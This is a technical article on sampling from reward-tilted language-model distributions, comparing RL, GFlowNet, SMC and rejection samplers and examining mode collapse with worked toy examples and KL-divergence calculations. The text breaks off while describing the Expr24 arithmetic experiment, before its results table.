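# Measuring mode coverage and sample quality of reward-tilted text samplers

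## Reward-tilted text distributions and what matching them means

A language model assigns a probability to every text that could follow a prompt. A reward-tilted distribution reweights those probabilities by a score, so that high-scoring texts become more probable, low-scoring texts become less probable, and texts with equal scores keep their relative probabilities. Such distributions arise when developers train chatbots on human preferences, when a program must generate text that obeys a constraint, and when safety researchers look for rare harmful outputs before a model's release. Their formula is simple, but sampling from them is hard, so researchers use approximate samplers. These can produce excellent texts while leaving out most of what they should produce.

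### The target

Write p0 for the base model, that is, the language model before any tilting. The potential φ gives each complete text y a non-negative score. The target distribution σ is then

σ(y) = p0(y) φ(y) / Z

where the partition function Z, the sum of p0(y)φ(y) over all texts, makes the probabilities add up to one. The notation follows Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*. For any single text the product p0(y)φ(y) is cheap: one pass through the model and one call to the scorer. Z is the expensive part, because the sum runs over more texts than anyone could list. Nor can one simply write a text from σ token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one), since the right probability for the next token depends on the scores of all the ways in which the text might continue.

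Potentials come in two common forms. A yes-or-no potential is 1 for acceptable texts and 0 for the rest. Then σ is the base model conditioned on acceptability, and Z is the base model's pass rate. The other form is φ = exp(r/β), where r is a reward and β is a positive constant. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) poses the sampling problem for any non-negative potential, with constrained generation and posterior inference as special cases.

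A toy case small enough to work by hand will help. The prompt is "To cool the room," and only four completions exist.

| Completion | p0 | φ | p0 × φ | σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a: "open the window" | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| b: "open a window" | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| c: "turn on the fan" | 0.1 | 6 | 0.6 | 0.30 |
| d: "draw the blinds" | 0.1 | 6 | 0.6 | 0.30 |

The third column of numbers adds up to Z = 2, and dividing each entry by 2 gives σ. The fan and blinds texts each rise from 10% to 30%. The probabilities of the two window texts fall but stay in the ratio 5 to 3 because the texts have the same score.

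### Why reinforcement learning has the same target

In reinforcement learning, the language model is called a "policy", and training changes it so that its texts receive more reward. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that reward alone is a poor objective for generating text. If one text has the highest reward, the best policy writes only that text. In the toy case, a policy that always writes "turn on the fan" is optimal. Neither better exploration nor a reward that captured human preferences perfectly would prevent this.

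The usual remedy is a penalty for moving away from the base model. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(q‖p), which is the average of log(q(y)/p(y)) over texts drawn from q. The divergence is zero when q and p are the same and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat. For a policy q, the penalized objective is

J(q) = E_q[r(y)] − β KL(q‖p0)

where E_q means the average over texts from q. Now substitute r = β log φ, and then p0φ = Zσ:

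J(q) = β E_q[log φ(y) − log(q(y)/p0(y))]

= β E_q[log(p0(y)φ(y)/q(y))]

= β E_q[log Z + log(σ(y)/q(y))]

= β [log Z − KL(q‖σ)]

Neither β nor log Z depends on q, so maximizing J means minimizing KL(q‖σ), and the unique best policy is σ. This direct proof follows Dymetman's *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and assumes only that β is positive and the reward has an upper bound. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) applies the same proof to an agent's multi-step histories. Korbak and colleagues reach the same result with a Bayesian argument. They treat p0 as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence, and obtain J as a lower bound on the log-probability of that evidence.

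The penalty, KL(q‖p0), measures how far q has moved from the base model, while KL(q‖σ) measures how far q still is from the target. A training curve that plots only the penalty doesn't show how far q is from the target.

The target σ also depends on β. The toy potential corresponds to β = 1 with rewards of 0 for the windows and log 6 ≈ 1.79 for the fan and blinds. Halving β changes the factor of 6 to 36, which raises the combined share of the fan and blinds in σ from 60% to 90%. Two policies trained with different β have different targets, so comparing their diversity gives little evidence about which one matches its own target better.

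Korbak and colleagues conclude that choosing a target distribution and approximating it are separate tasks, and that either can fail without the other. A sampler may match σ exactly and still produce bad text because the reward was bad. Measurements of how closely a sampler matches σ cannot detect a bad reward and are not intended to.

### The samplers

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) draws texts from the current policy, scores each by r(y) − β log(q(y)/p0(y)), and makes the better-scoring ones more probable. It clips the updates to keep the policy from moving far in one step. Its variant GRPO compares each text's score with the average score of a group of texts for the same prompt. The derivation shows that both are methods for lowering KL(q‖σ) when β is above zero. But many recent training runs set β = 0, which leaves no σ to match.

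Distributional policy gradient (DPG), introduced in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models* (2019), lowers the divergence in the opposite direction, KL(σ‖q). It samples a text y from the policy, or from an older copy of it, and raises the text's log-probability in proportion to σ(y) divided by the probability of drawing it. A text that is likely under the target but rare under the policy therefore gets a large update when it is drawn. Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, added an adaptive step in which the newly trained policy replaces the current sampling policy only if its estimated KL(σ‖q) is lower.

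A GFlowNet, or generative flow network, is a model trained to produce objects with probability proportional to their reward, here p0(y)φ(y). Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned language models this way in *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models*. Their loss compares the probabilities of partial and complete texts with the ratios implied by the reward, and squares the discrepancies. The loss can reach zero on every text at once if the model is flexible enough. The training texts need not come from the current policy, so Hu and colleagues also used texts from a replay buffer and from the policy sampled at a different temperature.

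Importance sampling corrects the draws without changing the models. Each text y drawn from a sampler q gets the weight w(y) = p0(y)φ(y)/q(y), and resampling the texts in proportion to their weights approximates σ. If q equals σ, every weight equals Z, so a popular diagnostic is how even the weights are, as summarized by the effective sample size.

Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) makes the correction during generation. It extends many partial texts, called particles, in parallel, copying the promising ones and dropping others. Zhao and colleagues identify promising particles with a learned twist function, which estimates the potential to come. In the toy case the ideal twist is 1 for a text that begins with "open" and 6 for one that begins with "turn" or "draw". A large number of particles from the base model split 80:10:10 over these openings, and resampling by the twist changes the split to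 40:30:30, which matches σ exactly. With ten particles, however, there is a 35% chance (0.9 to the tenth power) that none begins with "draw", and resampling cannot restore the missing opening because it only copies existing particles.

Rejection sampling draws from the base model and accepts each text with probability φ(y)/M, where M is an upper bound on the potential. The accepted texts follow σ exactly, but the method can require many draws. With M = 6, the toy sampler keeps every fan and blinds text and one in six window texts, accepting a third of its draws overall. For a yes-or-no potential, it needs an average of 1/Z draws per accepted text. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (2025) notes that this number is exponential in the KL divergence between target and base model. Adaptive versions record invalid texts and never draw them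 again, but *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (2025) reports software-testing tasks on which a standard adaptive sampler still rejected over 99% of its draws after 1,000 samples. The bound M is another difficulty when the potential is a learned reward. *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (2026) analyzes a version that estimates the normalizer and caps the number of trials. Its output is exact with high probability, but only if the assumed bound is large enough.

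Markov chain methods start from one text and repeatedly propose changes to it, accepting or rejecting each according to a ratio of target probabilities, in which Z cancels. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) runs such a chain at inference time, and the approximation improves as the chain runs longer. It compares the chain with best-of-n, which draws n texts and keeps the one with the highest reward, and which does not attempt to sample σ. Markov chains have trouble moving between dissimilar texts. In the toy example, the chain can move from one window text to the other by swapping "the" for "a", but to get from a window text to a fan text it must change several words at once or pass through nonsense. Hu and colleagues say that good proposals for multi-modal text distributions are difficult to craft, and Khalifa and colleagues add that convergence can be very hard to assess in practice.

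### Good texts, all modes, right shares

People who say that a sampler "works" may mean that its individual texts are good, that it reaches every mode (a group of texts that count as one solution under some stated rule), or that it samples each mode in proportion to the mode's probability under the target. A sampler can easily meet one of these criteria without meeting all three.

The policy that always writes "turn on the fan" produces only perfect texts, and its average reward is 1.79, well above the 1.08 of σ itself. It is still a terrible sampler of σ. A second sampler, q1, never writes "draw the blinds" and keeps a, b and c in their target proportions, rescaled to (0.357, 0.214, 0.429, 0). A reader would find nothing wrong with any text it writes. A third sampler, q2, follows q1 99% of the time and writes "draw the blinds" the other 1%, which gives (0.354, 0.212, 0.424, 0.010). Because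 q2 can produce every completion, it passes a test of reach, even though "draw the blinds" should appear 30% of the time. A hundred draws from q2 will not include "draw the blinds" with probability 0.37, so in an experiment of that size nobody could reliably tell q2 from q1 by which texts appear.

Hu and colleagues found a case where a model produced good outputs in the wrong proportions. They asked GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, for a random integer between 0 and 100. After PPO training, it almost always produced valid numbers, but their distribution stayed heavily skewed. This is because the expected gradient is zero when all outputs are valid and earn the same reward. After GFlowNet fine-tuning, the KL divergence from the samples to the uniform target was 0.0000975 nats, compared with 3.37 for the original model.

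Theorem proving shows how sample quality can differ from coverage. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write proofs that the proof checker Lean can verify. It reports pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled proofs is correct. The GRPO-trained model scored far higher than the untrained model at k = 1, but the untrained model had overtaken it by k = 16. On one problem, the GRPO-trained model generated the same proof in all 16 samples.

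This may not show a failure to match σ, for two reasons. The default GRPO run had β = 0, so it had no tilted target in the sense used here, and a variant with β = 0.1 kept its coverage much better. Also, pass@256 counts a problem as solved if at least one proof checks, so it measures how many problems a prover can solve more than how many different proofs it can find for each.

Shares themselves matter when the goal is a property of the whole collection. Khalifa and colleagues distinguish "pointwise" conditions, which every text must meet, from "distributional" ones, which only the collection can meet. Their example is a generator that always writes about sports and mentions female characters half the time. The 50% can only be checked across many texts. Increasing variety is not enough to meet such a condition, because a sampler can produce varied texts in the wrong proportions. *Sample What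 You Say* (2026) argues that, for models that must follow a stated distribution, methods that restore diversity are no substitute for matching that distribution.

### Three distances from the target

Total variation distance is the simplest to picture. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities two distributions assign to each text, which equals the largest difference in the probability they assign to any set of texts. It ranges from 0 to 1. The distance from σ is 0.30 for q1, all of it due to the missing blinds, and 0.29 for q2.

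Reverse KL is KL(q‖σ), averaged over the sampler's own texts. For q1 the calculation takes one line. Every text that q1 writes is 1/0.7 times as probable as it should be, so the average of the log-ratio is log(1/0.7) = 0.357 nats. The blinds do not enter the average, because q1 never writes them. The only trace of their absence is that everything else is somewhat too frequent. For q2 the sum has two parts:

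0.99 × log(0.99/0.7) + 0.01 × log(0.01/0.3) = 0.343 − 0.034 = 0.309 nats

The calculation for q1 generalizes to any sampler that keeps a fraction m of the target's probability in the right proportions. Its reverse KL is log(1/m), which is 0.69 nats if the sampler loses half the target's probability and 4.6 nats if it loses 99%. KL divergences add up over the tokens of a text, so for long texts a few nats may look like ordinary imprecision, even though a sampler that has lost nearly all the modes can have a reverse KL that small.

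Forward KL is KL(σ‖q), averaged over texts from the target. Here the blinds count for 30% of the average whether or not the sampler ever writes them. For q1 their log-ratio has a zero in the denominator and the divergence is infinite. For q2 it is

0.7 × log(0.7/0.99) + 0.3 × log(0.3/0.01) = −0.243 + 1.020 = 0.778 nats

after rounding. If q2 wrote about the blinds once in a million texts instead of once in a hundred, its forward KL would rise to 3.5 nats, while its total variation distance would be 0.30 and its reverse KL 0.357, as for q1.

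| Sampler | Average reward | Reverse KL | Forward KL | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ itself | 1.08 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Base model p0 | 0.36 | 0.335 | 0.382 | 0.40 |
| q1 (no blinds) | 0.77 | 0.357 | infinite | 0.30 |
| q2 (1% blinds) | 0.78 | 0.309 | 0.778 | 0.29 |
| Always the fan | 1.79 | 1.204 | infinite | 0.70 |

Which sampler is closest to σ depends on the measure. The untrained base model is the worst of the first three approximations by total variation, the best by forward KL, and between q1 and q2 by reverse KL. Since J = log Z − KL(q‖σ) when β = 1, a training run that ended at q1 would lower the objective from 0.358 to 0.336, even though it would double the average reward.

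The choice between the KL directions depends partly on what one can compute. Reverse KL needs texts from the sampler, which are plentiful, while forward KL needs texts from σ, which are not available. DPG can still minimize forward KL by weighting the policy's own texts, so *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) overstates the difficulty when it calls forward KL intractable as a training objective. But a divergence estimated from the sampler's texts can miss regions that the sampler rarely visits, as Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) observe in *PosteriorBench*. For example, a hundred draws from q1 contain no information about blinds, however carefully they are weighted.

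Xun and colleagues regard an infinite forward KL as uninformative, because one missed text is enough to make it infinite, so they cap each text's log-ratio at 50. Under that rule q1 would score 14.8. With a cap of 10 it would score 2.8, so for a sampler that drops a whole mode, the score depends mostly on the cap. Reverse KL can also be infinite. Dymetman shows that this happens for every ordinary language model when φ is zero on some texts, because such a model gives at least a tiny probability to every text, including forbidden ones. Xun and colleagues avoid this problem by reporting separately how often the sampler produces an acceptable text and how well its acceptable texts match the target.

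Forward and reverse KL are both zero only at σ, so dropping a mode minimizes neither. Textbooks often call reverse KL "mode-seeking" and forward KL "mode-covering", which is a useful summary but wrongly suggests that dropping a mode is optimal under reverse KL. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses these terms for reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning respectively. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) reports a toy problem with 100 actions and two separate rewarded regions. GRPO covered both regions at every positive β tested. Self-distillation, in which the model learns from a copy of itself that has seen a correct answer, collapsed to one region at every β. The paper attributes this collapse to self-distillation having a different optimum, a distribution tilted by resemblance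 to the sampled answers.

Reverse KL does damage when the policy cannot represent σ and has to approximate it. Dymetman gives an example with five texts, three of them valid, and a reward of 1 for validity. One candidate policy spreads over the valid texts in the right proportions but produces invalid text 7% of the time. Another puts 88% of its probability on a single valid text and produces invalid text 2% of the time. Their total variation distances from the base model restricted to valid texts are 0.07 and 0.54. Yet for small β (below about 0.064 in this example), the penalized objective ranks the second candidate higher, because its five-point advantage in validity outweighs the difference in spread. The target itself can also lack variety. According to *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, weak regularization combined with equal rewards for correct answers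 tends to specify a concentrated target whichever direction of KL the regularizer uses, and a sampler that matched such a target perfectly would still produce little variety.

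## How concentrated the target distribution is before any sampler is run

A sampler that writes the same solution sixteen times may have missed most of the target distribution σ, or it may have matched σ closely because σ puts nearly all its probability on that solution. Counting distinct outputs doesn't distinguish these cases. But the base model, the reward and β completely determine σ, so we can work out much of its shape before running a sampler.

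### The ratio of two target probabilities

Let y1 and y2 be two texts with rewards r1 and r2. Both target probabilities contain the unknown factor 1/Z, which cancels in their ratio:

σ(y1)/σ(y2) = [p0(y1) exp(r1/β)] / [p0(y2) exp(r2/β)]

= [p0(y1)/p0(y2)] · exp((r1 − r2)/β)

Everything on the right-hand side of the formula takes little compute. The formula also holds for whole modes if all texts in a mode have the same reward. The base probability of a mode is then the sum of the base probabilities of its texts.

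Suppose a mathematics problem has two correct methods, and the base model uses one of them 100 times as often as the other. Both earn a reward of 1, so the exponential factor is exp(0) = 1 for each, and the ratio in σ is 100:1 at every β. Lowering β removes wrong answers but doesn't increase the rarer method's share of the correct ones. Sixteen correct solutions drawn from σ itself would all use the common method 85% of the time.

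Suppose the base model assigns two texts equal probability, but one scores higher by 1. At β = 0.1, the higher-scoring text is exp(10), or about 22,000, times as probable under the target distribution. The higher-scoring text can also be the one that is less probable under the base model, as in the last column of this table, which gives σ(y1):σ(y2).

| β | Base ratio 100:1, equal rewards | Base ratio 1:1, y1 scores 1 higher | Base ratio 100:1, y2 scores 1 higher |
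|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100:1 | 2.7:1 | 37:1 |
| 0.5 | 100:1 | 7.4:1 | 14:1 |
| 0.2 | 100:1 | 148:1 | 1:1.5 |
| 0.1 | 100:1 | 22,026:1 | 1:220 |

In the last column, the two texts are equally probable at β = 1/log 100 ≈ 0.217, and σ gives both a substantial share of the probability only near that value.

### The case that the objective itself specifies collapse

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, Anthony GX-Chen and four coauthors build on this ratio to study the policy that training would produce if it found the exact global optimum. They informally call a target multimodal if all high-reward texts have high probability under it, and they argue that under common settings it is not. When rewards vary and β is small, the top-scoring texts hold nearly all the probability. At β = 0.001, which the paper describes as commonly used, a reward gap of 0.1 multiplies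 the ratio by e^100, or about 2.7 × 10^43. When all correct answers earn the same reward, as is standard for problems with a checkable answer, the target keeps the base model's relative probabilities among them.

Between these cases, β determines whether the target favors the text with the higher reward or the text more likely under the base model. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this on a space of 100 tokens with two rewarded regions. One had reward 0.75 and log base probability −4.05, and the other had reward 1.0 and log base probability −5.95. The ratio of their target probabilities is one at β = 0.25/1.90 ≈ 0.132, so the favored region should switch there. The trained policy switched between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

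*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same optimum but draws the opposite conclusion, that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, because every option keeps a nonzero probability. The two papers agree on the mathematics but use the term "mode collapse" differently. A probability of one in 10^43 is nonzero, but no experiment will detect it. However, the title of GX-Chen's paper is too strong for the equal-reward case, where the target is only as lopsided as the base model. If the base model spreads its probability evenly over ten correct methods, σ does too, at every β.

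The base model's preferences persist when the penalty is reversed. With β KL(p0‖q) in place of β KL(q‖p0), GX-Chen and colleagues derive a different optimum, β p0(y)/(Λ − r(y)), where the constant Λ is above the highest reward and makes the probabilities sum to one. Two texts with equal rewards have equal denominators, so the 100:1 ratio remains. They also prove that the gradient of this objective is not, in general, the gradient of a forward KL to any fixed target. A forward-KL penalty toward the base model therefore differs from forward-KL matching of σ, and the intuition that forward KL covers all modes does not apply to the penalty.

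Adding an entropy bonus, η times the policy's entropy, to the objective flattens the ratio. The target becomes proportional to p0(y)^(β/(β+η)) · exp(r(y)/(β+η)), so setting η = β reduces the 100:1 ratio to 10:1. This also halves the weight of the reward in the exponent, so low-scoring texts gain probability as well.

### Changing the reward to change the target

GX-Chen's remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), leaves the penalty alone and adjusts the reward:

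r̄(y) = r(y) if r(y) < τ

r̄(y) = r(z) + β[log p0(z) − log p0(y)] if r(y) ≥ τ

Here τ is the threshold for a good text, and the anchor z is a good text that has high probability under the base model. Putting r̄ into the target cancels p0(y), so every text above the threshold gets the same probability, p0(z) exp(r(z)/β)/Z. In the 100:1 example with β = 0.1, the rarer solution gets a bonus of 0.1 × log 100 ≈ 0.46, which makes the two equally probable.

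This new target is uniform over texts, not over modes, so a method with a thousand acceptable phrasings would get a thousand times the probability of a method with one. MARA also replaces σ with another distribution, so its greater variety is not evidence that it samples the original σ more accurately.

In the paper's simplest language-model experiment, Qwen2.5-3B has to generate a random integer that is either 1 or 2, and either answer earns a reward of 1 if it is in the right format. With the ordinary penalty, across several values of β and random seeds, all but one of the runs produced only one answer by the end, usually 1, which the base model already preferred. With MARA, many runs came close to an even split and still learned the format.

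The experiment supports the proposed fix better than it supports the explanation of the problem. Because 1 and 2 earn the same reward, the target distribution σ keeps the base model's ratio between them at every β and for every seed. Any run that settled on 2 therefore missed the target. Runs that settled on 1 also missed it, unless the base model wrote 1 nearly every time.

MARA's gains on larger tasks are modest. GX-Chen and colleagues trained the chat model Qwen3-1.7B with a learned reward and estimated how many distinct ideas appeared in ten answers. The model averaged 4.01 before this training, and 3.96 and 3.88 after training with two standard algorithms. With MARA it averaged 4.14 using a reverse-KL penalty and 4.62 using a forward-KL penalty. The standard errors were about 0.25, so the reverse-KL gain is within the noise, and the standard algorithms had barely lowered the count. In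 a molecule-design task, MARA raised the number of unique molecules scoring above 0.8 from 6,569 to 6,834, but the number of structurally well-separated molecules fell from 67 to 59.

### The case against the reverse KL

*Beyond Mode Collapse* gives the more common explanation, which is that training minimizes a reverse KL, a mode-seeking divergence, so GRPO reinforces the first high-reward solution it finds and stops exploring others. Kruszewski and colleagues also attribute lost diversity to the reverse KL, and Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers have neglected other divergences as a solution.

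*Beyond Mode Collapse* starts by maximizing reward plus α times entropy. The optimum is exp(r(y)/α)/Z, which does not include the base model. Because GRPO has no entropy bonus, the paper takes α to zero, and the target concentrates on the single highest-scoring solution.

This step undercuts the conclusion, because if the target is a single point, minimizing forward KL also puts all the probability on that point. The concentration then comes from the target, not from the direction of the divergence. If several solutions tie for the highest reward, as correct answers do under a yes-or-no reward, the limit splits the probability equally among them. The paper adds that a KL penalty toward the base model does not help, because the policy still collapses to one mode within the high-reward region. By the ratio formula, the exact optimum does this only when the rewards or the base model single out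 one mode. Otherwise, the policy has failed to reach its optimum, and that failure needs a separate explanation.

The paper's method, DMPO, adds a loss to GRPO. For each group of sampled solutions, it computes one distribution proportional to exp(r/α) and another from the policy's length-normalized log-probabilities. The loss is the mean squared difference between them. On hard combinatorial problems posed as text, a score for solution quality rose from 40.1% under GRPO to 43.9% under DMPO. This is evidence of better solutions, but the score does not measure coverage. DMPO also changes both the target and the divergence, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the KL direction.

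### When the direction of the KL matters

The textbook account of reverse and forward KL is correct for restricted samplers. When a single bell curve is fitted to a target with two separate humps, minimizing reverse KL places the curve on one hump, while minimizing forward KL stretches it across both. GX-Chen and colleagues reproduced this, then replaced the bell curve with a categorical distribution that could take any shape. Minimizing either KL then recovered both humps.

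Dymetman worked out a restricted case exactly, using the 27 three-token sequences over {0, 1, 2}. A sequence is valid if its first and third tokens match. The base model generates a valid sequence about 35% of the time and spreads that probability over all nine valid sequences. But the policy's third token can depend only on the second, so the policy cannot represent the target.

At β = 0.2 the trained policy put 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222, which it can write by copying the previous token. At β = 0.1 it put 97% on 000 alone. As β falls, the target σ instead approaches the base model restricted to valid sequences, which gives about 49% to the six sequences that the policy had nearly stopped producing. At very small β the policy's total variation distance from that restricted model was about 0.67, although another policy in the same restricted policy class reaches about 0.37.

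Minimizing forward KL within the same family kept the coverage, but the resulting policy produced valid outputs only 39% of the time, barely more often than the base model. When the family cannot contain σ, the direction of the KL determines whether coverage or validity suffers.

The optimizer can also fail when the policy family is flexible enough to match the target. Dymetman let the third token depend on both earlier ones, which made an exact match possible. Gradient ascent from the base model still collapsed at small β, even with exact gradients. Starting from a policy already trained at a moderate β reduced the collapse substantially. In the toy problem of Nicolicioiu and colleagues, however, GRPO covered both rewarded regions at every positive β.

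The shape of σ always matters because it determines how varied even a perfect sampler's outputs would be. The direction of the KL also matters when the sampler's family or training prevents it from reaching σ.

### Maximizing reward without a penalty

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, trace the collapse to reward maximization itself. They consider a policy that picks outcome i with probability p_i, computed by a softmax over adjustable scores, and follow exact gradient ascent on the average reward. If a_i is the advantage of outcome i, meaning its reward minus the current average reward, then

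d/dt log(p_i/p_j) = p_i a_i − p_j a_j

Each outcome's update is its advantage multiplied by its probability. Suppose two correct outcomes have probabilities 0.3 and 0.2, and one wrong outcome has the remaining 0.5. With rewards of 1, 1 and 0, both correct outcomes have an advantage of 0.5, but their updates are 0.15 and 0.10. The log of their probability ratio therefore grows at a rate of 0.05, which increasingly favors the more probable outcome even though both have the same reward.

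Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse is inevitable and that the ratio grows exponentially. For equal rewards, the claim of exponential growth is too strong. As the wrong outcome disappears, the advantages of the correct ones approach zero and the drift slows. Solving the equations for this example shows that the ratio eventually grows like the square root of training time, so each further tenfold increase takes a hundred times as long. If every outcome earned the same reward from the start, the ratio would not drift.

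A KL penalty changes where the process ends. Each reward r_i in the equation becomes r_i − β log(p_i/p0_i), and the drift stops when this quantity is the same for every outcome, which happens exactly when p = σ. An outcome loses advantage when its probability is above its share under σ and gains advantage when it is below. For any positive β, this balance point keeps the base model's ratios among equally rewarded outcomes. Sinha and colleagues say that the penalty merely opposes the pressure to collapse and needs careful tuning, which fairly describes training at small β but omits this property.

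Reaching that point can take a very long time. The update to an outcome's score is still proportional to the outcome's probability, so an outcome whose probability has fallen to one in a million recovers very slowly, even with exact gradients. This may be part of why Dymetman's unrestricted policy got stuck.

As a correction, Sinha and colleagues propose dividing each reward by the current probability of its outcome. Without a KL penalty, the balance point is then a distribution proportional to reward. On a grid world with many equally good modes, the corrected method reached all of them, while GRPO concentrated on one. Like MARA, it targets a distribution other than σ.

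### What to state before a coverage number

A coverage result means little without β and σ's own spread over modes. Both are needed because the effect of β depends on the base model. When the reward is 1 for valid texts and 0 for the rest, Dymetman gives a formula for the β at which 90% of the target is valid. This β is about 0.23 if the base model produces valid text 10% of the time and about 0.455 if it does so half the time.

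The β that training applies may differ from the one in the configuration file. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) compared four ways of adding the KL penalty when training on the policy's own fresh samples in *A Comedy of Estimators*. Subtracting the log-ratio log(q/p0) from the reward gives the correct gradient on average. Putting the same log-ratio directly into the loss adds a gradient that averages zero, so in expectation any β acts like β = 0. The estimator that GRPO usually puts into the loss gives the right KL value on average, but its gradient is biased. With either of these last two methods, training does not approach σ at the nominal β.

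When rewards are equal, the expected spread is easy to estimate by drawing texts from the base model and sorting the correct ones into modes. Each mode's share of these texts estimates its share under σ among correct texts, although the estimate omits any mode that never appears in the draws. When rewards are unequal, each text must first be weighted by exp(r/β).

If mode m has share s_m of the target distribution, then n draws from a perfect sampler reach, on average, Σ_m [1 − (1 − s_m)^n] different modes. If one of ten correct methods has a share of 91% and the other nine have 1% each, sixteen draws would show 2.3 methods on average, compared with 8.1 if all ten had equal shares. A sampler that produced two methods in sixteen draws would be performing about as expected in the first case but would be far from its target in the second.

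## Small text tasks whose target can be computed exactly

If a task is small enough, a computer can list every possible text, calculate σ for each one, and compare a sampler with the complete target, including any modes the sampler never reached. This gives each mode's exact share, whereas drawing from the base model gives only an estimate.

### Two ways to compute the target

The direct way to compute the target is to list every possible text. A vocabulary of V tokens allows V^L texts of length L. DNA has four letters, so there are 65,536 strings of length 8 and about a million of length 10. A program can compute p0(y)φ(y) for every string, sum these values to get Z, and divide each value by Z to get the string's target probability. With a language model's full vocabulary of, say, 50,000 tokens, this is impractical even for very short texts, because there are 2.5 billion texts of length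 2 and 125 trillion of length 3. Small tasks therefore restrict the vocabulary, the length or the grammar.

The other way is to start from the ends of the texts and sum backwards. For a prefix s, let ψ(s) be the average potential of the finished text if the base model continues from s. This is the optimal twist function, which SMC methods with learned twists try to approximate. On a finished text, ψ equals φ. On anything shorter,

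ψ(s) = Σ_v p0(v | s) ψ(sv)

where v runs over the possible next tokens, including the end-of-text token, and sv is s with v added. Working back to the empty prefix gives Z. The same values give the target's own next-token probabilities,

σ(v | s) = p0(v | s) ψ(sv) / ψ(s)

so a program that has ψ can write texts from σ one token at a time. In the toy case of cooling a room, where ψ is 1 after "open" and 6 after the other two openings, the empty prefix has ψ = 0.8 × 1 + 0.1 × 6 + 0.1 × 6 = 2, which is Z, and σ starts with "open" with probability 0.8 × 1/2 = 0.4.

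GFlowNet researchers call nearly the same quantity "flow". *Revisiting Non-Acyclic GFlowNets in Discrete Environments* (Morozov, Maksimov and colleagues, 2025) sets out the identities. For text, the flow through a prefix s is p0(s)ψ(s), the total weight of all texts that begin with s. It equals the sum of the flows to the prefix's continuations, and the flow at the start is Z.

With a neural language model, the recursion alone saves no work, because next-token probabilities depend on the whole prefix. Every prefix needs its own pass through the model, and there are slightly more prefixes than texts. The recursion saves work when many prefixes are equivalent for everything that follows and can be treated as one state. For texts of length L over a vocabulary of V tokens, having S states at each position reduces the number of steps from about V^L to about L × S × V. Suppose the base model picks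 each of 50 tokens with equal probability, and the potential requires one particular token to appear exactly three times in a text of length 100. The recursion only has to track whether the count so far is 0, 1, 2, 3, or more than 3. These five states require 25,000 steps, whereas a list of all texts would have 50^100 entries.

Merging prefixes is valid only if neither the potential nor the base model depends on the differences between them. Suppose an arithmetic expression must equal 24. After "2+3×4" or "2+6×2", the finished sum is 2 and the current product is 12, so the same endings bring either prefix to 24. But if the base model is a neural language model, it will generally give those endings different probabilities after each prefix, so the recursion has to handle the two prefixes separately.

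In *Principled Gradient-based Markov Chain Monte Carlo for Text Generation*, Du, Amini and colleagues (2024) built a toy language model in which merging works. Each text is a ring of N tokens, each −1 or +1. Each pair of neighbors adds β to the text's log-weight if they match and subtracts β if they differ. The recursion only has to store the first and latest tokens, and the sum has a closed form, Z = (2 cosh β)^N + (2 sinh β)^N.

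Du and colleagues used the model to check Markov chain methods that follow gradients through the space of word embeddings. They compared each chain's long-run distribution with the target. COLD's was far from the target, while MuCoLa's was close for some step sizes but exact for none. Running either chain longer would not help, because both converge to the wrong distribution. On ordinary text, where nobody knows σ(y), it would be hard to tell this fault from slow convergence.

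### Expr24: arithmetic with a list of all solutions

In the Expr24 task, a language model writes an arithmetic expression equal to 24, such as 3×8 or 7+8+9. Wang, Lu and Wang (2026), in *Rooted Absorbed Prefix Trajectory Balance with Submodular Replay for GFlowNet Training*, fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on this task under a grammar that alternates numbers and operators and allows three to nine tokens. If every number is a single digit, there are about 26 million such expressions, so a computer can evaluate them all and list every correct one.

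The training reward adds 50 to the base model's log-probability when the expression is correct. In our notation, φ is e^50 for correct expressions and 1 for the rest, so σ is practically the base model's distribution conditioned on the expression being correct.

The experiment crossed three GFlowNet losses with four ways of replaying earlier texts during training. The trajectory balance (TB) loss is the squared difference between log q(y) + log Z and log[p0(y)φ(y)] for each complete text, where log Z is learned. Subtrajectory balance (SubTB) imposes a similar condition on every stretch between two points in a text, treating each point as a possible place to stop. RapTB, which Wang and colleagues propose, keeps TB and adds conditions only for stretches that begin at the start of the text. It also credits a prefix with reward that its continuation earned.

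Reward-prioritized replay (RP) keeps the highest-reward texts in a buffer of 200. A variant called PRT draws a fixed fraction of each replay batch from the top reward tier and the rest from the other texts. Submodular replay (SubM), also proposed in the paper, selects 200 texts that score well and together resemble as many candidates as possible. Oracle replay draws from the list of solutions. It is impractical because it needs that list in advance, but it separates the problem of finding solutions from that of sharing probability among them.

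Wang and colleagues drew 6,400 expressions from each trained model and repeated the experiment with three random seeds. "Coverage" in the table is the number of distinct solutions found, divided by 6,400 or the size of the solution list, whichever is smaller. The last three columns compare token frequencies. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric and bounded variant of KL divergence.

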